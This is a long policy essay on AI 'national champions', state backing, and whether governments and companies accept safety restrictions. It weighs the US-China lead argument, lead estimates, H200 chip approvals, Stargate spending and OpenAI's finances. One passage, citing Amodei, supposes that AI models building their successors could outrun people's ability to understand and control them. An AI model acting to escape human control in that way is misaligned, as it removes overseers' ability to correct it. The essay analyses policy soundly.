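# National AI champions, state investment and the incentive to accept safety restrictions

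## What a national AI champion is and whose incentives are in question

A national AI champion is an AI company whose commercial success a government treats as a national interest and supports for that reason, whoever owns the company. Governments have long promoted champions in steel, aircraft, energy and computers, usually arguing that the country needs a large firm of its own in an important industry. AI adds a complication because several heads of the leading companies describe their own product as a possible cause of catastrophe, and the government that promotes such a company is also the one that would have to restrain it.

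In the United States the label came close to official use in November 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stan (2026) recounted in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*. The plan was tied to the American AI Exports Program, through which the Commerce Department promotes packages of American chips, models and software to foreign buyers. The department later selected 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The programme's own rules use the term "National Champion Enterprise" differently. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it means a foreign company that joins an American package in exceptional cases,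 and the consortium may then export only to that company's home country.

### Champions, frontier labs and state backing

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, France's Mistral or China's DeepSeek. Some national champions are frontier labs, but others, such as the chip company Nvidia, are not. Not all champions lead the field. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a public AI company run by several middle-sized countries, calls Mistral a national champion but puts its chatbot's reach in France, its home market, below 4 per cent. A government whose champion is in that position has no lead to protect, though it may worry just as much about falling further behind.

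A national champion need not be state-owned. Musacchio and Lazzarini (2012), in *Leviathan in Business*, a survey of state capitalism, describe national champions as "private or state-owned firms chosen to receive government assistance". MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Compete Against the New Breed of National Champions* calls the Chinese telecoms company Huawei a champion, and treats heavy subsidy, open or implicit, as enough to qualify. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) gives historical examples of both kinds. Brazil founded the aircraft maker Embraer as a government company in 1969 and privatised it in 1994, while Korea subsidised the Hyundai conglomerate and at times shielded it from foreign competitors. When a state does hold shares, it often holds only a minority. Even a small holding can give the government a veto over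 certain company decisions if it is a "golden share".

State backing therefore has to include any public support that raises a company's value or lowers its costs, not only ownership. Equity is the most visible form. The US government took 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board, Quartz reported. Governments also give grants. In 1968 the British government used research subsidies to merge several computer firms into one champion, ICL. Guarantees shift risk to the taxpayer, and the law firm Baker Botts lists loan guarantees and political risk insurance among the tools open to exporters that the Commerce Department selects. Contracts bring revenue, as when the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies use the labs' models. Support can also take the form of computing power. Finland and the European Union gave the Finnish AI company Silo time on their supercomputers,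 and the benefit of that public investment passed to the American chipmaker AMD when it later bought Silo.

The remaining forms of backing cost the treasury little. Officials can speed up the approval of a favoured company's data centre or its connection to the grid. They can also speed up export licences, and the American AI Exports Program offers its consortia priority processing of their applications. Officials can also use diplomacy to help the company make sales, through what the International Trade Administration calls "government-to-government advocacy and engagement". As unwire.hk's *特朗普政府擬選逾 20 間 AI「國家冠軍」 NVIDIA、OpenAI 入圍助拓海外市場* (2026) pointed out, designation does not guarantee a loan, a licence or an order. Much of what a champion receives is an expectation of favour, which the government can withdraw more easily than money it has already paid.

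### Control without ownership

That dependence is central to what some analysts call soft nationalization, in which a government gains control over frontier labs through many policy levers without taking ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes it as a continuum. The first stage is visibility, where the state requires reports, evaluations and notice of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, where officials have a say over who may use a model and when the company may release it. The third is operational integration, where labs run classified projects, rely on defence contracts and receive priority access to chips and power. The last is formal seizure, which the article predicts governments will use only in a crisis. The article describes China's approach as "state steering" because Beijing already has so many levers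 that it has less need to seize anything.

Share ownership can therefore be a poor guide to how much control a government has over a company. The US government is Intel's largest shareholder but has no governance rights there. It owns no part of Anthropic, yet in June 2026 it restricted access to one of that company's models.

### The restrictions at issue

A safety restriction is a binding or agreed limit on how a company trains, tests, releases or uses an AI model, adopted to reduce harm. Restrictions differ a great deal in what they cost. From light to heavy, they run roughly as follows:

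1. Disclosure. The company informs the government or the public. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the usual requirements into notice before a frontier training run, information about physical security and cybersecurity, reports on large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests.
2. Outside audit. Independent examiners check whether the company does what it claims to do.
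3. Testing before release. Evaluators examine a model before customers get it. A US executive order of 2026 created a voluntary version, in which labs give the government access for 30 days.
4. Staged release. The company lets a few vetted users in first. Anthropic did this with its model Mythos, which it gave only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.
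5. Limits on use. Certain applications stay off the table whoever the customer is. Anthropic refuses to let its models serve mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.
6. Orders to stop training or deployment.

The order is only approximate. A ban on one military application may hurt a company more than a month of testing if the military is the customer it most wants, and a test does little to restrict a company if nobody has the authority to act on a bad result. It also matters whether rivals must comply. A champion might fight a unilateral rule, which binds only one company or country, but welcome the same rule if it were coordinated so that rivals were bound at the same time.

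### Imposing and accepting

Debates about champions and safety often conflate the government's decisions with the company's. A government decides whether to impose a restriction, how strict to make it and whether to enforce it. A company decides whether to accept the restriction, resist it through lobbying, litigation or refusal, or evade it, for instance by moving a training run abroad. A company may also make a safety commitment, which is a limit it places on itself, and later keep or drop it.

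Recent American cases show that a government's decision on whether to impose safety restrictions can diverge from a company's decision on whether to accept them. The executive order on testing rejected any licensing regime and left the labs to choose whether to take part. The Cairo Review adds that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access anyway, so participation may be less voluntary than it appears. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the usual roles were reversed, as the company held to its limits on use and the government wanted them removed. That dispute contradicts any theory in which governments always push for safety and companies always resist.

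Each side also acts on what it expects of the other. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that a company might give the state a small stake, such as the 5 per cent that OpenAI has reportedly discussed, as "political insurance" against harsher regulation later. If that worked, the government would never impose the regulation, and the company would never have to decide whether to accept or resist it.

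Backing could move either decision in several ways, and some of them point towards strictness:

| What backing creates | Government's decision to impose | Company's decision to accept |
|---|---|---|
| A national lead to protect | Laxer: a limit on the champion helps a foreign rival | Laxer: the company can present resistance as patriotism |
| Large sums at stake | Laxer: a pause threatens investment and growth | Laxer: delay postpones the revenue that must repay investors |
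| A state shareholding | Laxer: a restriction lowers the value of public assets. Stricter: a golden share supplies a veto | Laxer if the company expects shelter; stricter if the shareholder insists |
| Political protection | Laxer: officials defend the company against other regulators | Laxer: resistance carries less risk |
| An expected rescue (soft budget constraint) | Stricter: the state would pay for a failure | Laxer: the company takes risks it would otherwise avoid |
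| Dependence on chips, permits and contracts | Stricter: officials can restrict without a new law | Follows the government's wishes, whether strict or lax |
| Public association with the product | Stricter: voters blame the sponsor for an accident | Stricter: a reputation for safety helps sales abroad |

Research on state-linked companies gives no reason to expect state ties to push labs in a single direction. Okhmatovskiy and Nieto de Castro (2025) note that such companies often benefit from government support but may also suffer from government intervention. Kalash gives the most direct argument for expecting laxity, which is that a government that holds shares in a lab may go easier on it in investigations and in rules on liability for harm. On the other side, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes that governments make access to the latest AI chips conditional on taking part in a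 safety regime. Because these chips are scarce, a lab would then lose more by evading the rules than by obeying them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that high quality and safety standards can themselves strengthen national competitiveness, which supports the bottom row.

The row on dependence concerns what a government can do, whereas most of the other rows concern what it wants. More power over the labs makes it easier for a government to restrict them, but doesn't by itself make restriction more likely. A government with every means of pressuring a champion may choose not to use them for fear of losing its lead. It may also use them to remove a safety limit, as the Pentagon tried to do.

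### What would count as evidence

An effect of backing is a change in conduct that follows the backing and would not have happened without it. The second condition is harder to establish. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that OpenAI told the US government state-level AI rules could harm the country's competitiveness and national security, and that Google asked for preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. Both companies are champions by any reasonable definition. But a company without public support would have the same motive to make these arguments, so the submissions alone cannot show that backing made either company less willing to accept restrictions.

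People can also cite a company's champion status to defend it without changing the outcome. When an antitrust investigation of Nvidia became public, the journalist Dylan Matthews asked whether the United States really wanted that for a successful champion in a strategically critical industry. Interfluidity's *Industrial policy without national champions* (2024) took up his question. Nvidia's status had not kept the authorities from opening the investigation.

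Economists can do better where the data allow it. *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder*, by Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio, studied publicly traded Brazilian firms in which the government held minority stakes through its development bank. It used panel data, which track the same firms over several years, to compare firms with themselves before and after the state invested and with firms in which the state did not invest. It found that the stakes raised returns on assets. A comparable study of safety conduct would need many frontier labs, some with state backing and some without. There are only a handful, most have some form of state backing, and their models change within months.

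The American export programme might have offered a substitute if the Commerce Department had ranked by score the 78 applications from which it chose 33 consortia. Researchers could then have compared the groups just above the cut-off with those just below, which would otherwise be much alike. However, Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026) reports that the department uses no set scoring system and asks each applicant to explain how its proposal advances US national interests. The winners may therefore differ from the losers in political closeness, whose effect researchers want to measure.

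The remaining tests are rougher. If officials apply the same rule more leniently to a company the state backs than to one it does not, backing is a plausible cause, and more so if internal documents give it as the reason. Backing is also a plausible cause if a lab drops a safety commitment soon after winning it, while a similar lab without state backing keeps its own. If a government halts its own champion's product despite visible harm to its own interests, that is evidence against a simple account of capture. The hardest effect to test is officials never drafting a rule because everyone assumes the champion would object. This leaves nothing to compare, and it may well be the most common effect.

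## The argument that restricting a champion costs a country its lead

American officials who decline to restrict a leading AI company usually cite competition with China. A government could make this argument without owning a share in any lab or signing a contract with one, but state backing gives the argument more weight because a government tends to count any delay to its champion's products as a national loss.

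### Five premises

Politicians and companies rarely set the argument out in full. Assembled from their statements, it runs as follows:

1. The United States leads China in frontier AI, and the lead matters because the country that is ahead will gain lasting economic and military power.
2. A safety restriction slows the American companies that hold the lead.
3. The same restriction leaves their Chinese rivals free to continue at full speed.
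4. The time lost is worth more than the safety gained, since a less careful country might otherwise reach the most dangerous capabilities first.
5. What is good for the champion is good for the nation, so the public shares in any loss the company suffers.

If all five hold, a government that restricts its champion makes its citizens poorer and no safer.

Vice President JD Vance argued for an unrestricted American lead at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), includes his warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He credited America's "open regulatory environment" with attracting investment, and cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, probably over half of it in the United States. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that the AI future would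 not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", though RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) includes his concession that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window".

A month later, OpenAI added the point about rivals in its submission on the White House's planned AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He argued that US states' safety laws give China an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He therefore asked the federal government to preempt state rules on "frontier model security", citing SB 1047, a safety bill that California's governor had vetoed. In return, companies would work with the federal government voluntarily. Lehane made a similar argument about copyright, because he expected American labs to respect limits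 on training data that Chinese labs would ignore.

In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading labs to slow down, President Donald Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he thought winning would itself help to address the risks. In posts that month, he predicted that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history, and warned against killing "the Golden Goose" (The Western Journal, *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social*, 2026). On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" the technology (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

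Trump also said that the United States was leading "by a lot". Lehane had called the lead narrow eighteen months earlier, yet both men concluded that the government should hold back. The gap may have changed in between, but if a narrow lead rules out restriction because the country has no time to spare, a wide lead should leave some time for it. A defender could reply that every month of lead is precious however many there are, but that is a much stronger claim and needs its own argument.

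### How large the lead is

Three organisations have estimated the US lead over China in months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes an estimate published in May 2026 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covers one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives the most recent figure, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks model capabilities. Two other reports measure the gap in per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) comes from China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

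| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026, in The Decoder | One Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with leading US models in five fields | About 8 months, and widening |
| AISI, mid-2026, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026, in Ahmed | Chinese and US models | 6 to 7 months, possibly growing to 9 |
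| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026, in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | Performance of Chinese and US models | 6 per cent, against an average of 10 to 15 over the previous 12 months |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Performance of the top Chinese and US models | About 3 per cent |

Percentage scores are a poor measure of how far one model trails another in time. When a test becomes easy enough for every good model to score above 90, the gap in scores narrows even if the weaker model still arrives half a year late. Months are more useful for judging a delay, but they also depend on the choice of test. On a public test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, according to takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian-language news item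 on CAISI's method. On one cybersecurity test it scored about 32 per cent against 71 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The same item reports that two of CAISI's nine benchmarks are private and that the gap is widest on those two. Outsiders cannot reproduce the results of private tests, but developers are less likely to have trained on the questions.

The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points to an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. CAISI does belong to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad. AISI has no such stake in the American lead, but its estimate is narrower, covering only cyber tasks and open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run.

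Rankings can also change within weeks. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The newspaper quotes the scholar Samm Sacks, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Most of these comparisons also rest on released models. If American labs hold back stronger models than Chinese labs do, the true American lead is longer than it appears in these comparisons.

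A lead of roughly four to nine months therefore seems real. Whether it brings lasting power is much less certain, because none of these estimates measures what a country gains by being ahead. In most industries, a competitor who arrives six months late still does good business. AI might be different if models became able to build their successors, because a small lead could then grow by itself and become decisive. Haste would also be most dangerous in that case, because the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, as Amodei says in the essay that The Western Journal quotes. He says the process has begun across the industry.

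### What a delay costs

If a government suspends a model for 18 days, the suspension equals about 15 per cent of a four-month lead, 8 per cent of a seven-month lead and 7 per cent of the eight-month lead given by CAISI. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the company makes no progress during the suspension while its rivals continue to work. A suspension keeps customers from using a finished model, but the company's researchers can still train the next one.

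The competitive argument is strong against a long unilateral ban on training but weak against a test before release, because a ban slows development while a test only delays release. If every model had to wait out the 30 days of the voluntary American testing scheme, the champion's lead at release would shrink by a month and then hold steady. A rule that slows development would keep shrinking the lead for as long as it applied. If a champion six months ahead had to work at 90 per cent of its former speed while its rival kept to the old pace, it would lose a tenth of a month of its lead every month, and the lead would last five years. At half speed the lead would last one year, and if training stopped completely it would last six months.

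A government can use a model that has not been released to the public. The US National Security Agency was using such a model, Anthropic's Mythos, to find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, according to reports cited by The Cairo Review. If the lead matters mainly for national security, the US government was already benefiting from it. A company that releases a model late loses mostly revenue and experience with users. Revenue pays for later training runs, so a long enough suspension would eventually slow development.

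Restricting one company also threatens the country's lead less than the company's own. When Kimi K3 ranked ninth, the models above it came from four American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. An order against any one of them would have left the other three ahead of China. The restricted company would have a serious grievance and might well describe its loss as a national one, but the country's lead would shrink by at most the gap between its best lab and its second best.

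Another problem with the argument is that safety rules have little to do with the resources labs depend on. In a later submission, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the Action Plan's view that the lead depends on "chips, data, talent and energy". A safety test takes some staff time and computing power, but planning rules for data centres and copyright limits on training data affect those four resources far more directly, so the competitive argument is more plausible for those rules. When Trump gave the example of a champion driven abroad, Google's plan to build a large plant in Finland, he was complaining about American permits.

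Vance also said in his speech that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", which fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument. The incumbents are largely the companies that Washington now treats as champions. If he is right, restrictions would burden start-ups most and help the champions gain ground at home. Restrictions could still lose the country its lead if they slowed every American firm and the small ones most, but then the case against them is partly a case in favour of the champions' smaller competitors.

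### Whether rivals stay free

Chinese labs work under government controls, although Trump wrote in September that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in the way of AI. The Cairo Review lists the filing and registration of models, cybersecurity reviews, data rules and informal guidance from officials. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also notes that China pursues its own governance of AI. These controls weaken the claim that China is an unregulated rival, but they don't show that the burden is equal, since a rule on registering a model may delay a lab much less than an order to withdraw one.

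Restrictions on American labs can also slow Chinese labs that copy American models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, which transfers part of the capability at a fraction of the cost. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distilling advanced American models in an "aggressive, malicious and targeted" way. To the extent that the accusation is correct, the speed of Chinese developers depends on when American labs release their models. If an American lab releases a model a month later, the copy also comes a month later, so the delay would not reduce the lead over a rival that only copied.

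Restrictions on access can lengthen the American lead, even though Chinese labs clearly do more than copy. NDTV reports that some observers took Kimi K3 as evidence that they do. Ahmed connects the lead's possible growth to nine months with American chip rules and American labs' defences against distillation. A staged release keeps a dangerous model away from both criminals and foreign competitors. So does a duty to guard a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. OpenAI objected to some restrictions but asked for others. Lehane proposed security requirements for foreign data centres that hold American technology, including protection of model weights and controls on personnel. A disclosure rule could shorten the lead if it made technical details public, which is a reason to have labs report to the government in confidence.

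Security restrictions can drive customers away, however. The Cairo Review warns that as Washington gains more influence over releases, foreign users will find Chinese open-weight models more attractive, because no American official can switch them off. Price also makes these models attractive. The Decoder reports that the American coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one and can sell it for much less than OpenAI or Anthropic charge. In his submission, Lehane uses "winning diffusion" to mean getting as much of the world as possible to build on American systems. A country can keep its lead in capability and still lose that contest, so a government that wants to protect "the lead" has to decide whether it means capability or adoption.

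### The H200 approvals

If fear of losing the lead drove American policy, it should be most visible in the sale of advanced chips, which export controls have long kept from Chinese labs. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records, released by a congressional committee chair, showing that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent and Alibaba are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

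None of these chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals may have done little to reduce the US lead, but they show what officials were prepared to risk. Supporters of chip sales usually argue that Chinese developers who buy American hardware stay dependent on it and have less reason to improve their own. If that is right, officials judged that the United States could keep its lead even with hundreds of thousands more chips in Chinese data centres. It is then hard to see why it could not keep its lead through a month of safety testing. A defender might answer that chip sales earn money and testing does not, but that shifts the argument from the lead to revenue.

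Policy has since tightened. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against a loophole that Chinese developers had used to rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties in Congress want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Concern about the lead evidently influences American policy, but in the H200 case a champion's sales took priority over it for several months.

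Nvidia is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a champion's success is the nation's success, because it gains from selling to Chinese labs that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also champions. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Trump as valuing the industry both for global competition and for driving the stock market, and a chip sale can serve the second aim while harming the first. The public also seems unconvinced that it shares in the companies' gains. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* cites an August 2026 survey in which 75 per cent of respondents opposed data centres in their communities.

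### Who should decide to slow down

The claim that lost time outweighs added safety is the hardest to test, because it compares a known delay with a disaster of unknown probability. Its defenders have not quantified either one, and some of them accept delay when a company chooses it. When Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of slowing down, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told them to "go ahead" and to stop pretending that they needed permission. Yet in July, according to NDTV, Sacks had used Kimi K3 to argue that the United States could not risk slowing development through excessive regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty legislation would lose the race to China, but he hoped that the companies would take the lead in making AI safer. OpenAI announced that it had delayed its latest model over safety concerns the day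 before Trump promised never to stifle the industry. In Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*, he calls for "tremendous self-regulation" and says that existing agencies already provide the law enforcement needed.

A month's delay shortens a country's lead by the same amount whether a chief executive or an official orders it. Anyone who accepts a company's delay but rejects a government's must therefore have a reason other than the lead. One respectable reason is that a lab knows more about its unreleased models, as Sacks conceded. Another is that a lab can reverse a bad decision in days, whereas a statute may last for decades. But a company weighs its own losses more heavily than those of strangers. Sacks answered that liability for a damaging cyberattack already gives the labs a strong motive for caution. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI had asked the government for liability protections, which would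 weaken that motive.

Some critics object to framing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the language of a race is dangerous whether or not one is under way, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, describes how American politicians came to present regulation as an obstacle to innovation and support for the industry as the government's proper role. It traces the change to the last months of the Biden administration, so the argument is not unique to Trump. It also notes that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of motives,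 though a company's argument can be sound even if it has a selfish reason for making it.

The Cairo Review makes a narrower criticism, aimed at Anthropic. It says the company conflates the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that America must keep a decisive advantage over China. This, it argues, gives Beijing reason to see every safety standard as a tool of containment. Each government then draws its labs closer, which intensifies the rivalry that was supposed to justify doing so.

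Defenders reply that the rivalry exists regardless of how Americans describe it. Lehane cites the Chinese Communist Party's determination to overtake the United States by 2030. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* defends Vance's position on broader grounds, favouring "permissionless innovation" over European-style precaution. Under this approach, people may build first and regulators respond to actual harm. That defence does not depend on competition with China. It is weakest for irreversible harms, the kind that most concern the labs' own leaders.

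Anyone who objects to a restriction mainly because rivals would remain free of it should welcome one that binds them too. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted even that, because the United States was ahead: "Why would I want to do anything?" According to The Cairo Review, Lehane has since suggested that America instead use its lead to build a global system of oversight, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly with China as a member. On that view, the lead is most valuable for bargaining, and America should use it before China catches up.

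## How much money is committed to frontier AI and how much of it is public

A delay costs money and also shrinks any lead over rivals. The larger the investment in a champion, the easier it is for the company, its lenders and its friends in government to argue that the country cannot wait. But the sums politicians cite often combine money companies have spent with money they only hope to raise, so they can exceed actual spending by hundreds of billions of dollars.

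### Stargate on paper and on the ground

An announced investment is a non-binding statement of intent. A contracted investment is money a company has signed to pay, usually over many years and often with conditions that let it withdraw. Spent money has already gone into land, buildings and chips. A safety restriction threatens each differently, since a company can quietly shrink a plan but cannot get its money back from a finished data centre.

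Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI, was announced at the White House in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a new company "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The other initial shareholders were Oracle, a software company, and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi.

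By November 2026, nearly halfway through the four years, one Stargate site was running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the campus in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment and cost $31.2 billion, about 6 per cent of the announced sum. The estimate includes two buildings that Epoch AI assumes are running, based on the pace of earlier construction. In September, Oracle, which owns the chips, confirmed the delivery of only six of the eight buildings. Counting only those six would reduce the cost to about $23.4 billion. Builders had begun clearing the land in May 2024, eight months before the announcement, so some of this money might have been spent in Abilene even without Stargate.

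The other sites are further behind. The table takes planned capacity from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey published in April, and adds later news from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam* and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Capacity means total power, including cooling, so Abilene comes to 1.2 gigawatts rather than 0.8.

| Site | Planned capacity | Latest known state |
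|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Running; six of eight buildings confirmed in September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Under construction; no computing power online in July 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction in September 2026; capacity expected in late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Under construction; no computing power online in July 2026 |
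| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

The $31.2 billion understates total spending because Epoch AI counts a building's cost only once the building is running. In July it listed Milam's cost to date as zero, although the first building there already had steel framing and a roof in March. Its estimates for Abilene, Shackelford and Milam are also all about $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that it multiplies power by a standard price rather than adding up invoices. Actual spending on Stargate is therefore uncertain by many billions of dollars, but it's very unlikely to be near $500 billion.

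Companies have contracted for computing capacity much faster than they have built it. In April 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts of American computing capacity, originally set for 2029, but it was counting signed contracts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* notes that OpenAI had contracted three of the ten gigawatts in the previous 90 days, two of them from Amazon. At the time only two buildings were running at Abilene. In August OpenAI leased a single 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

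Neither plans nor contracts guarantee that the money will be spent. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) reports that Oracle and OpenAI gave up an expansion at Abilene after long negotiations over financing, though Oracle said it had completed leases for another 4.5 gigawatts elsewhere. OpenAI also paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway. In New Mexico, Oracle sent the developers a force majeure notice, a formal warning that events outside its control might keep it from meeting its obligations. Oracle cited possible delays in power supply and permits, and the notice could reduce what it has to pay, according to Kiến Thức's *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt*, a Vietnamese news report.

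### Who is paying

Most of the money spent on AI infrastructure comes from established technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together had capital expenditure of about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, an increase of 77 per cent, according to a Financial Times count made after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the final total may be higher. Not all of this is for frontier AI, since the same budgets cover ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. The companies can pay for much of this spending with profits from their other businesses.

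OpenAI has no other business to draw on. In February 2026 it told investors that it would need about $600 billion of computing power by 2030. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the figure had risen to $856 billion by July. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* says the company expected annual revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, for a total of $840 billion over the five years. Even that much revenue would not cover the computing bill, let alone salaries, and OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in.

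The bill may since have shrunk. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a partisan blog post relaying a Wall Street Journal report, puts it at around $750 billion through the end of the decade. The post also puts OpenAI's annualised revenue in November at roughly $50 billion, unchanged since September and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook.

Adding OpenAI's computing plan to the capital expenditure of the big technology companies would count some money twice. When Amazon builds a data centre and rents it to OpenAI, the construction appears in Amazon's capital expenditure and the rent appears in OpenAI's plan. Investment rounds overlap with both. Amazon and Nvidia sell computing power and chips, so some of what they invest in OpenAI may return to them as revenue. The same round can also be reported more than once. Nairametrics lists commitments to OpenAI in February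 2026 of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. It then lists a $122 billion round in March at a valuation of $852 billion. These are almost certainly one round reported at two stages, since 730 plus 122 is 852.

The announced size of a funding round can also exceed the cash that the company receives. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research institute, argues that OpenAI had raised only about a third of the $122 billion, or roughly $40 billion. He says this in the podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Patterson and Mallaby) but does not show the calculation there. The Financial Times, as relayed by CNA, treats the $122 billion as raised but expects OpenAI to use it up by 2028.

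On 6 November 2026 OpenAI closed the first part of its next round, raising about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reports that it had wanted up to $30 billion at $1.5 trillion, while the Bloomberg report that Nairametrics used gives the valuation it wanted as $1.4 trillion. OpenAI had since cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. Freedom Bunker describes the company as still struggling to close the round in early December. The $11 billion is about 4 per cent of the cash that OpenAI expected to consume by 2030, so the company has to keep persuading investors. Mint's *OpenAI raises $11 billion at $1.25 trillion valuation* lists tighter AI regulation among the market's worries that week in November.

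### How much of it is public

The US government's own shareholdings are small compared with these sums, and apparently none is in a frontier lab. CFR's Jonathan Hillman and his team counted 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion in shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later). The Intel stake accounts for a third of that value. In the podcast, Rebecca Patterson attributes 17 of the deals to the Commerce Department, seven to Defense, six to the International Development Finance Corporation and two to Energy. These add up to 32, not 30, perhaps because agencies shared some deals.

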